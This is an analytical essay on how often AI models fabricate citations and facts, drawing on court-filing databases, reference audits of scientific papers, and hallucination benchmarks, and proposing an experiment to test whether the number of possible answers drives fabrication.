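**discovered fabrications = documents × share written with AI × fabrications per AI-written document × share the author misses × share that someone else detects and reports**

Only the third factor describes the models, and the false-to-true ratio is just one influence on it. The other factors depend on people and institutions. Two imaginary fields, each producing 100,000 documents a year, show how much those factors matter.

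| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written with AI | 20% | 60% |
| Fabrications per AI-written document | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share the author misses | 10% | 50% |
| Share that someone else detects | 80% | 20% |
| Discovered fabrications | 800 | 1,200 |

Models fabricate less than half as often in Field B, yet Field B has 50% more discovered cases. Field B also has 4,800 undiscovered cases, compared with 200 in Field A.

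Something similar has happened in the courts. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's default models hallucinated a much smaller share of case citations in late 2025 than in the GPT-3.5 era, but the number of fabrications discovered in court filings multiplied over the same period. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 court decisions about hallucinated content by 29 December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. This is most likely because far more people were using the models, although judges had also learned what to look for.

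### The Charlotin database

Those figures come from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began in 2025. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to cover all fake citations.

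Each entry is one decision, regardless of how many invented cases it concerned. A decision from January 2026 concerned six, and many others concerned one.

Most entries involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Worldwide, Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

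Nobody has counted how many lawyers or how many unrepresented people use AI to write filings, so the split does not show which group is more likely to file a fabrication.

Charlotin also classifies the errors. The table covers 49 decisions dated 13 to 26 January 2026, excluding one duplicate. A decision can appear in more than one row.

| Error | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 46 | 94% |
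| Misrepresented source, such as a real case that does not support the argument | 15 | 31% |
| False quotation | 11 | 22% |

Invented cases probably dominate the table because they are the easiest to catch. An opponent who looks up the citation finds nothing, or finds a different case. Someone has to read a real case to notice that it was misdescribed. Even then, a judge has less reason to suspect AI, because lawyers misdescribed cases long before chatbots existed. The table includes only what courts notice, so models may misdescribe real cases far more often than the table shows.

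Courts do not always check for fabrications, either. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, one of the 49, the court did not establish whether the brief contained any hallucinations, but Charlotin's checking software found at least two, along with several misrepresentations.

### Are court cases falling?

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. That is plausible, but part of the decline may disappear as he adds older decisions.

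The four figures sum to 1,390. If they are grouped by decision date, the other 944 entries predate 2026. The database held only about 712 entries at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added roughly 230 of the older decisions later, increasing the pre-2026 total by about a third. He has had the least time to add decisions from the latest quarters. The fourth quarter was also little more than half over when Robert reported the figures, and at the same pace it would end at about 200.

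Even a real decline could have several causes. Lawyers may be checking their filings more, or judges may have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them. Courts also rule some time after the filings are made, so a case decided in the autumn may concern text that an older model wrote months earlier.

British case counts depend heavily on what the search covers. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October. A month later, Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales that year. The second count covers only one year and part of the United Kingdom, but it includes a wider range of problems. In one case, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interview transcripts into a victim's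 statement that would make a judge weep, which involved no invented precedent.

### Three incidents from 2026

On 9 September, New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief in a murder appeal. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that the lawyer had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial. The brief contained made-up police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. A citation checker would not have caught this, because testimony is found in the trial record, not in a database of case law. That record was probably not in the model's training data, so unless the lawyer supplied the relevant parts, any details it produced would be guesses.

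In another case, reported by AFP, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The new version contained seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. In an order of 18 May, the judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and required three hours of training, but still granted part of the motion.

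In the third incident, a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". In *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, the blogger guestposter (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. If so, a tool with web access fabricated the case, and neither the tool nor the prosecutor checked that it existed.

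All three lawyers failed to check what a model gave them. Their cases are evidence about the fourth factor in the product, the share of fabrications that authors miss, but not about how many accurate answers the same tools gave other lawyers.

### A fake citation of unknown origin

On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two fictitious cases. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough. She could not explain how they got into the brief, but said nobody had used generative AI to write that part. The court did not decide where the citations came from, but it struck them out, along with the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

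Axis Intelligence, which runs a different incident tracker, nevertheless listed the case and gave "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. Its published rules exclude judgments that do not establish the origin of a false citation, so it should have left this case out.

The lawyer's denial doesn't rule out AI, but an AI origin is often only an inference. Charlotin's database lists the tool only as "Implied" for 41 of its 49 January decisions. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 321 marked "Implied" and another 145 "Unidentified". Most of these inferences are probably right, because lawyers seldom invented whole cases before 2023. But people have always garbled citations, and nobody seems to have measured how often courts encountered untraceable cases before chatbots, which is the baseline needed to subtract the human errors.

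### Two audits of biomedical papers

Researchers can search for fabrications more thoroughly in published papers than in court filings, because they can check every reference in millions of articles. Two audits from May 2026 did so and reached very different results.

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000, and published the results in *The Lancet*. The problem was growing, and by early 2026 one paper in 277 contained at least one fabricated reference.

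In the other audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references from four collections. The table gives the share they estimated to be hallucinated in August 2025.

| Collection | Contents | Hallucinated references |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
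| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |

The 0.27% rate for PubMed Central is one reference in 370, or 65 times the overall rate in *The Lancet*. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the collection had 8,140 hallucinated references for August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in their entire study period.

Timing explains a small part of the gap, because the *Lancet* total includes papers from 2023, when such references were rare. The early 2026 figure of one affected paper in 277 would mean a rate of about 0.014%, assuming two fabricated references per affected paper and 51 references per paper, the average in Zhao and colleagues' sample. That is still about a nineteenth of 0.27%.

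The rest must come mainly from what each team counted. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references that they classed as fabricated. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) describe the method as automated checks of more than 125 million references against PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The published denominator is only 97.1 million, presumably because the checks could not settle the remaining references. If so, the excluded references probably contained a disproportionate share of the fabrications, since a reference to a nonexistent paper is harder to resolve than a reference to a real one.

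Zhao and colleagues estimate how many references are hallucinated overall, without labeling any single reference as fabricated. They look for each title in two large databases, use a small language model to remove items that are not academic works, and search Google Scholar for the remaining titles. Some real references always fail these checks because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the team measures how many failed before chatbots became common and treats any later excess as hallucination.

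This method can count fabrications that nobody could prove individually, but it also counts real references that have become harder to find. Before the Google Scholar search, 1.54% of references had no match, nearly six times the final excess for PubMed Central. If authors began citing more reports, software or very new preprints, more real references could go unmatched and be mistaken for hallucinations.

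There is good evidence that drift does not explain the entire rise in the failure rate. The rate was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose in all four collections, and it rose more in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. Zhao and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound because they check only titles and allow small differences in wording, but the figures are a lower bound only if ordinary failures stayed constant. The *Lancet* figure is probably too low, and Zhao and colleagues' figure could be wrong in either direction, so the true rate for PubMed Central in 2025 plausibly lies between the two.

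### From 17% to 0.14%

Counting failed lookups as fabrications can inflate the fabrication rate, as happened in one audit. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. A reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of errors, and İlter checked the same papers again. The November version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, puts the rate at 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012.

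The first audit used a program to extract citations from PDFs, which often lose the spaces between words. When a web address followed a DOI, the program could read both as one long identifier, fail to find it and label it a hallucination. This accounted for 116 of the 154 "broken links". Other supposed citations were fragments of tables and captions. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

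The first audit flagged 939 citations as phantoms. İlter matched 731 of them to entries in the authors' own source files, and none was a fabrication. The other 208 matched no reference and were probably scraps of text. Nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers the first program had failed to read.

This can happen even with a much better checker. Suppose 14 of every 10,000 references are fabricated, and a checker catches all 14 but also wrongly flags a small share of the real ones.

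| Real references wrongly flagged | False alarms per 10,000 | Measured rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.15% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.24% | 58% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.14% | 12% |
| 17% | 1,698 | 17.1% | 0.8% |

Even a checker that is right about 99% of real references would overstate fabrication eightfold here. At the *Lancet* rate of one fabricated reference in 24,000, it would produce about 240 false alarms for each fabrication.

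Real checkers also miss fabrications. The automatic part of İlter's second audit flagged 49 candidates, only five of which were fabricated. It classed eight other fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. İlter found these eight by reading the entries, with help from Claude, and no second person independently checked the verdicts.

The 0.14% figure is also less precise than it looks. İlter's 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% treats each reference as a separate draw, but 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. Without those two, the rate would be about 0.02%, so a different sample of 50 surveys could easily give a much higher or lower figure.

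### Fabrications at two computing conferences

Checking flagged references by hand removes most false alarms, but it doesn't show how many fabrications were never flagged. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and its staff reviewed the references the software flagged. They reported 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* analyses these 100 citations.

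Zhao and colleagues' method would probably find more. They estimated that 0.39% of references in arXiv papers are hallucinated. At that rate, 4,841 papers with about 30 references each, the arXiv average, would contain about 570 of them. This rough comparison suggests that GPTZero missed many fabrications, that the arXiv estimate is too high for these papers, or both.

The NeurIPS analysis classifies 66 of the 100 citations as total fabrications, meaning that nothing in them matches a real work, and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Pure invention may be less common than that, because the definition of total fabrication requires a false identifier, yet many of these citations had working links to unrelated papers, according to the same analysis. One person did all the classification. In İlter's much smaller set, by contrast, nine of the 13 fabrications were made from parts of real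 publications.

A fabricated citation in a paper may also be copied from earlier work rather than newly invented by a model. One NeurIPS paper cited a nonexistent work called "Neuralrgb-d", which an early version of an arXiv preprint had already cited. The NeurIPS authors or their model may have copied it. If fake references spread this way, the number in print can grow even when models invent no new ones.

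Denny and colleagues checked computing education papers by hand and found a higher share affected. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3% of papers. The team counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no matching publication and some detail was demonstrably false, such as an impossible page range.

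In one part of their study, a program flagged 1,278 references whose authors seemed wrong, but hand checking showed that more than half of the flags came from faults in the tools or the data. The team discarded 450 because the program had linked them to the wrong publication. In another 229, the printed paper was correct and the error was in the publisher's database.

### Can these counts rank domains?

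Counts from different audits cannot be used to rank fields by how often models fabricate, and the order can even reverse depending on whether fabrications are measured per reference or per paper. İlter found fabrications in 0.14% of the references in AI survey papers, but in four of the 50 papers, or 8%. The surveys' rate per reference was lower than that of PubMed Central in Zhao and colleagues' audit (0.27%), but their rate per paper was 22 times that of the biomedical papers in *The Lancet*. Survey papers have long reference lists, about 186 entries each in İlter's sample, so each paper has more chances to include a false one.

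Comparing fields within a single audit removes the differences in method but not the other factors. Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in social science and computer science. Yet models asked to write references did relatively well in those same fields, with Naser's audit showing this for AI and Algaba and colleagues' audit showing it for the social sciences.

Heavier use of AI could reconcile these results. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.44 between estimated AI writing and hallucination rates across arXiv subfields. That accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so differences in how carefully people check could also matter. Before 2023, authors whose papers contained unmatched references had published 73% less than their peers in SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. Small teams and authors working alone also had higher rates.

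Peer review appears to explain little of the difference between PubMed Central and SSRN. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived. If journals generally remove only about 15% of them, the rate in PubMed Central would have been about 0.32% before review, still far below SSRN's 1.91%. However, this test covers only preprints that journals accepted, so it misses any fabrications that led an editor to reject the paper. arXiv's moderators also let through an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent citations, although the submissions they rejected had a hallucination rate of 2.2%.

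The content of the fabrications is better evidence about models than their number. Real researchers named in hallucinated references in arXiv papers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. This bias toward well-known names is what one would expect if models guess from what they saw most often in training. Authors may also have contributed to the pattern by keeping these references, because a famous name looks more credible.

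To turn discoveries into fabrication rates, researchers would need four numbers for each field:

- how many documents people wrote with AI
- how many citations or other details the models supplied for them
- how many of the false ones the authors removed before filing or publishing
- what share of the remaining fabrications the audit catches, and how often it flags real items by mistake

None of the audits has all four. For courts, even the number of AI-assisted filings is unknown. If there were 2.3 million, the 2,334 decisions would mean about one discovered case per thousand filings, and if there were 23 million, about one per ten thousand.

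Researchers could estimate some of these numbers by drawing a random sample of filings and papers, including some from before 2022, and checking every citation by hand. They could measure how many fabrications a checker misses by planting known fakes in the sample. The number of fabrications that authors delete is the hardest to obtain, because those appear only in drafts and chat histories. Controlled tests avoid this problem because researchers can check everything the model writes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), for example, cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Such tests provide much better evidence than the number of people caught for comparing how often models fabricate in different domains.

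## Does the ratio predict fabrication across domains?

Comparisons between domains do not support the strong hypothesis. All five fields covered so far include details with a very high ratio of plausible falsehoods to truths, yet measured fabrication rates range from about 1% to 98%. The studies behind most of those rates counted different things, so the best evidence comes from tests of the same models in several domains.

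### The same models in law, research, medicine and code

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions are about papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half are about papers with 5 to 30. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The tested model's prompts included an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

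In the first three domains, an automated judge split the replies into single claims and checked up to five per reply. It looked for the cited source, read the full text where it could, and decided whether the source existed as cited and whether it supported the claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if either check failed, even when the source supported part of it. On roughly 120 claims about research, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim.

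Code rarely comes with citations, so for code the judge looked for packages, imports and functions that do not exist, and failed the whole reply if it found any.

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
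| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Research and medicine had higher fabrication rates than law and coding in all 15 model configurations without search. The ratio of plausible falsehoods to truths could explain this only if it were implausibly low in one domain, as with the gaps between fields of research references. If GPT-5.2-thinking guessed equally often in law and research, law could have at most 0.8 plausible falsehoods for each truth.

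The coding figures aren't directly comparable with the rest because they count replies that contain at least one invention, and a single reply can use many packages and functions. If each reply uses ten, and each of those has an independent 3.8% chance of being invented, 32% of replies will contain at least one invention. GPT-5.2-thinking's 32.2% for coding could therefore reflect a much lower error rate per item than its 33.5% for law.

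Most failures in the research domain involved unsupported content. For GPT-5.2-thinking, 28.1% of claims cited a source that failed verification, while 73.8% were not supported by the source they cited. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Some unsupported claims may be true but missing from the cited source, so these rates are higher than the rate of fabricated details.

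Fan and colleagues suggest that exposure explains the pattern. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, but its detailed findings often appear only in the full text. The researchers did not measure exposure, but their coding results fit this explanation. Python had a lower rate than Elixir, a far less common language, in all 17 configurations. For GPT-5, the rates were 28.7% for Python and 62.0% for Elixir.

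During conversations, the rates rose from turn to turn in the three domains with citations, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in the first turn came back later. In coding the rates fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to narrower requests that leave less room for invention. That would be an effect of the number of alternatives, but narrower requests may also need fewer packages and functions, leaving fewer chances for error.

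### How search changes the order of the domains

Web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. Across the three domains that share a scale, the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank from 41 percentage points to 4, and law went from the lowest rate to the highest. Search does not change how many false statements about a medical guideline sound plausible, so most of the original gap must have come from differences in what the model could recall.

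GPT-5.2-thinking improved less, from 53.8% to 38.2% on average. On research questions, search cut its share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. The remaining hallucinated claims cite a real source for something it does not support. Their share of all claims barely changed for GPT, from 47.2% to 46.2%, but halved for Opus, from 45.4% to 22.6%. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and that Claude relied more on encyclopedias while GPT cited more research papers.

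### Obscure items and invented ones

The long conversations mix several causes, so Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions in five domains: arts, geography, history, research and science. They saw no clear difference between the domains.

In arts and research, the models received questions written from the same templates about both real and invented items. The real items were obscure, and the questions covered details such as the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery or the DOI of a paper with six citations. The invented items were paintings and papers that do not exist. The models fabricated more about the real items and declined to answer more often about the invented ones.

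This is the reverse of what the ratio would predict. Every specific answer to a question about an invented painting is false, while a question about a real painting has one true answer. If the balance of false and true answers drove fabrication, models should have fabricated at least as often about the invented items as about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items, like half-known people, leave enough trace in the training data to encourage a guess.

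### Knowing little and guessing little

A benchmark that allows abstention can measure a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The prompt stated that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, and models had no search tools.

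They define the hallucination rate as

**wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)**

This measure leaves out the questions a model got right, so it roughly captures the last two factors of the fabrication rate combined: how often a model answers without knowing, and how often such a guess is wrong.

Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, released a revised question set in October 2026. The table combines three models from the original paper with two from the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Fable's hallucination rate, Gemini's share of right answers and the whole last column are calculated from the published scores.

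| Model | Question set | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | About 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | About 59% | 11% | 5% |

Within each question set, every model got the same questions with the same plausible alternatives. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but also more than twice as many wrong ones. Among the 2026 models, Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers but over four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model that small can't store many obscure facts, so it must almost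 always decline to answer.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3%.

*AA-Omniscience* covers several domains, but Jackson and colleagues scale the scores within each one, from the best model to the worst, so the scores show which model leads in law but not whether law is harder than health. They also kept questions that leading models found difficult, so even unscaled scores would give a distorted ranking of domains. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A ratio that is the same for every model in a domain can't explain why the leader changes from one domain to another.

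### How much a domain label explains

In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, the association between domain and hallucination was real but weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.112 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Squaring that figure suggests that which of the four domains a question came from accounts for just over 1% of the variation in whether the answer was hallucinated.

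The particular request can matter far more than the domain. *Refusing the Impossible* tested 17 models on code and found that the choice of model explained 15% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of prompt explained more than twice as much. A domain such as "law" or "code" includes requests with very different risks of fabrication, just as the year and the DOI in a single reference carry different risks.

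Evidence from inside models is harder to interpret. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) describes detectors trained to recognise wrong answers from the activity of individual neurons in five small open models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in others. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single mechanism. But the domains also differ in task, from answering trivia questions to judging the sentiment of financial news, and many of the questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false. The detectors may have scored lower in other domains because the format changed.

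### Fifteen kinds of answer

Sorting questions by answer type comes closer to testing the ratio. Alansari and Luqman (2026) report in *HalluScore* that names and numbers triggered hallucination most often in their earlier Arabic benchmark. Names and numbers have many alternatives, as the hypothesis requires, but they are also arbitrary facts that may appear rarely in training data, so this result can't separate the explanations.

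*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* removes the difference in exposure by using invented subjects, 200 for each of 15 types of question. Some types, such as the continent of a landmark, have few possible answers, while others, such as the name of someone's father, have a practically unlimited number. A check against Wikipedia and Wikidata found no resemblance to a real subject in 2,995 of the 3,000 prompts.

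The models had learned none of the facts, and every specific answer was false. This fixed two of the three factors at their maximum, so the fabrication rate is how often a model gave a specific answer. The test can show whether the number of alternatives affects that rate.

The best predictor of the fabrication rate was linearity, which measures how well one fixed linear formula turns a model's internal representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. Its correlation with the fabrication rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models. Linearity was high for the country of a landmark (0.94) and the constellation of a star (0.92), and lower for the chief executive of a company (0.62). The models tended to give a stock answer such as "United States" or "Scorpius" when one was available, and refused more often when they would have had to make up a person's name.

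These examples suggest that fewer alternatives go with more fabrication, the opposite of the strong hypothesis. The statistics allow a more cautious version of that claim. A regression on which model was used and the effective number of possible answers explained 61% of the variation in fabrication rates, and adding linearity raised this only to 65%. The number of answers and linearity overlap so much that 15 question types aren't enough to separate their effects. The regression table also doesn't show whether fabrication rises or falls with the number of answers.

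The prompt's wording had a much clearer effect. The table shows the average fabrication rate for the same 3,000 questions under three instructions.

| Model | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

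Removing the short-answer instruction lowered Qwen's fabrication rate from 87.1% to 27.2%, and replacing it with the invitation to say "I don't know" lowered the rate to zero, although the possible answers stayed the same. The test does not show whether these changes would also make a model decline questions about real subjects that it could have answered correctly.

### The five domains side by side

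The next table lists the five domains from the earlier sections. The ratios are rough, and each applies to the details named beside it.

| Domain | False answers per true one | Exposure | Do rules help? | Abstention | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case law | Trillions, for the full citation of one case | High for landmark cases, low for most others | Slightly: the volume suggests the year | Depends heavily on the prompt | 6.6% of case citations (GPT-5.1, no fixed case required) |
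| Scholarly references | Tens of millions, for combinations of real parts | High for a small, much-cited group | Only with the form | Under 3% in 24 of 26 models | 10% to 98% of responses (26 models) |
| Identifiers | Under 60 for issue numbers, trillions for DOIs | Often lower than for titles | Sometimes: check digits and publishers' patterns | 10% of fields missing | 2.8% of fields fabricated or taken from elsewhere (with search) |
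| Biographies | 364 for a birthday, about 40,000 for a dissertation title | Depends on fame | Hardly | 4% to 57% on short questions | 19% on questions about people (GPT-4.5) |
| Chemistry | 74 for aspirin's formula, about a billion for a registry number | High for textbook compounds, low for new drugs | Yes, for structures and names | Rarely measured | 1% to 46% of formulas (four models) |

The table is consistent with the weak hypothesis but hardly tests it, because no domain has a low ratio throughout. Individual questions with two possible answers are a better test. Older models were wrong about half the time when asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed a decision. Seven open models were wrong 5% to 42% of the time when asked whether a drug contains a benzene ring. Neither result is clearly worse than guessing.

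The strong hypothesis fits the evidence poorly. Identifiers include some of the highest ratios in the table but have one of the lowest fabrication rates. Fabrication rates for references range from 10% to 98% with the same requests and the same alternatives. When a study varied exposure or abstention within one domain, the rate usually changed a great deal. Rates differed somewhat in the predicted direction between precedents and statutes, and between the fields within one reference, but exposure differed as well.

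The low rate for identifiers is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the models in that test could search the web and received the paper's title and first author. Several other differences make the last column unsuitable for ranking domains:

- A rate per response, per claim and per field can differ several-fold for the same text, as the coding example shows.
- In the case-law test, models could choose which cases to cite. In the biography and chemistry tests, the researchers chose the subjects.
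- Some tests count an admission of ignorance as a safe answer, and others made one almost impossible.
- The models range from early 2025 to late 2026, a period of rapid improvement.

Even two tests of law produced very different figures. The 6.6% for GPT-5.1 counts only cases that do not exist or have the wrong name, while the 46.4% that Fan and colleagues recorded for GPT-5.2 without reasoning also counts real cases that the model misdescribed.

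### An experiment that would decide the matter

No published experiment seems to vary the number of possible answers while holding exposure fixed. Studies of made-up people come close. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), each person has a major from a list of 100, a birth city from 200, a university from 300 and a birth date from 33,600. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) gives 10,000 people one biography each, with details that range from a blood type to one of 67,200 birth dates. Every detail about a person appears equally often.

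Comparing these details would still mix several effects. A birth date is longer than a blood type and has internal structure. In the second study, the birth date also always comes first in the biography and the blood type last. Neither design lets the model abstain.

A better version would give each made-up person three similar-looking codes, such as "amber kettle", built from two lists of 100 words. One code would come from a set of 10, one from a set of 100 and one from all 10,000 combinations. The biographies would rotate the order and wording so that the codes differed only in their number of alternatives. Some people would appear once, some 10 times, some 100 times and some never. Miao and Kearns have already controlled such repetition by drawing the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, which makes most facts rare and a few very common.

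After this training, the researchers would teach the model to say "I don't know" about other people it had never seen, using all three kinds of code equally. They would then ask every question twice, once requiring an answer and once allowing abstention. The required answers show how much the model knows, after a correction for luck. If a code has *N* possible values and the model gets a share *a* right,

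**share known = (*a* − 1/*N*) ÷ (1 − 1/*N*)**

For example, if there are 10 possible values and the model gets 46% right, it knows 40% of the answers and guessed the other 60%, getting a tenth of those right. The second round shows how often it answers without knowing.

The result depends on how models forget. In one account, a model either remembers a code or has no idea, and the table assumes it has forgotten 40% of the codes. In the other, it keeps partial information about every code, as Guo and Li's memory theory suggests. Here the table assumes that the model keeps 10 bits per fact, so each false code has a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeming as good as the true one, and that the model picks at random among the codes it can't rule out.

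| Possible codes | Wrong if 40% are forgotten completely | Wrong if 10 bits remain of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 39.6% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 90% |

A flat result, like the one in the middle column, would refute the strong hypothesis for arbitrary facts. A steep rise, like the one on the right, would confirm it and suggest that memory is the cause. Repeating the experiment with larger models would test that explanation, because with more memory the rise should start at a higher number of alternatives. If the model were equally accurate on all three codes when required to answer, but abstained less on one of them, the number of alternatives would be affecting its decision to answer.

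A code from a set of 10 would still appear far more often in the corpus than a code from a set of 10,000, even if each person's biography appeared equally often. The researchers could remove this difference by using all 10,000 codes throughout and making the possible codes depend on a person's home town. Everyone in some towns would have one of the same 10 codes, while people in other towns could have any code.

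An easier test would work on commercial models. Researchers could ask for the birthdays of several thousand people of varying fame and score the month and the full date separately. The same sentences usually give both, so both appear in training data about equally often, but a month has 11 wrong answers and a date has 364. Blind guesses would be wrong 91.7% of the time for the month and 99.7% for the date, a ratio of about 1.09. A higher ratio in the models' answers would mean that they retain the month but not the day for some people.

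## Which fabrications a lookup catches

A simple search exposes nearly every invented item when few well-formed items are real, because it usually finds no match. But if most well-formed items are real, the search usually finds something and the error goes unnoticed.

### A thousand random inventions

Suppose a model invents 1,000 identifiers at random, and a program rejects those that aren't assigned to anything. The number that pass depends only on the fraction of possible identifiers that are assigned.

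| Share of well-formed strings in use | Inventions that pass | Inventions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 on average | Nearly all |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 990 |
| 4 in 10 | 400 | 600 |
| All, as with birthdays | 1,000 | None |

In the first row, the program has a 90% chance of catching all 1,000. The third row matches PubMed's eight-digit numbers, but more of a real model's invented numbers would probably pass because PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence.

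A second check compares the record with the claim. If the model gave a title with each PubMed number, comparing titles exposes practically all of the 400 fabricated numbers that passed the first check, because they lead to unrelated papers. This works no matter what share of possible numbers is in use. If the model gave only a number, someone has to read the paper and decide whether it fits the sentence that cites it.

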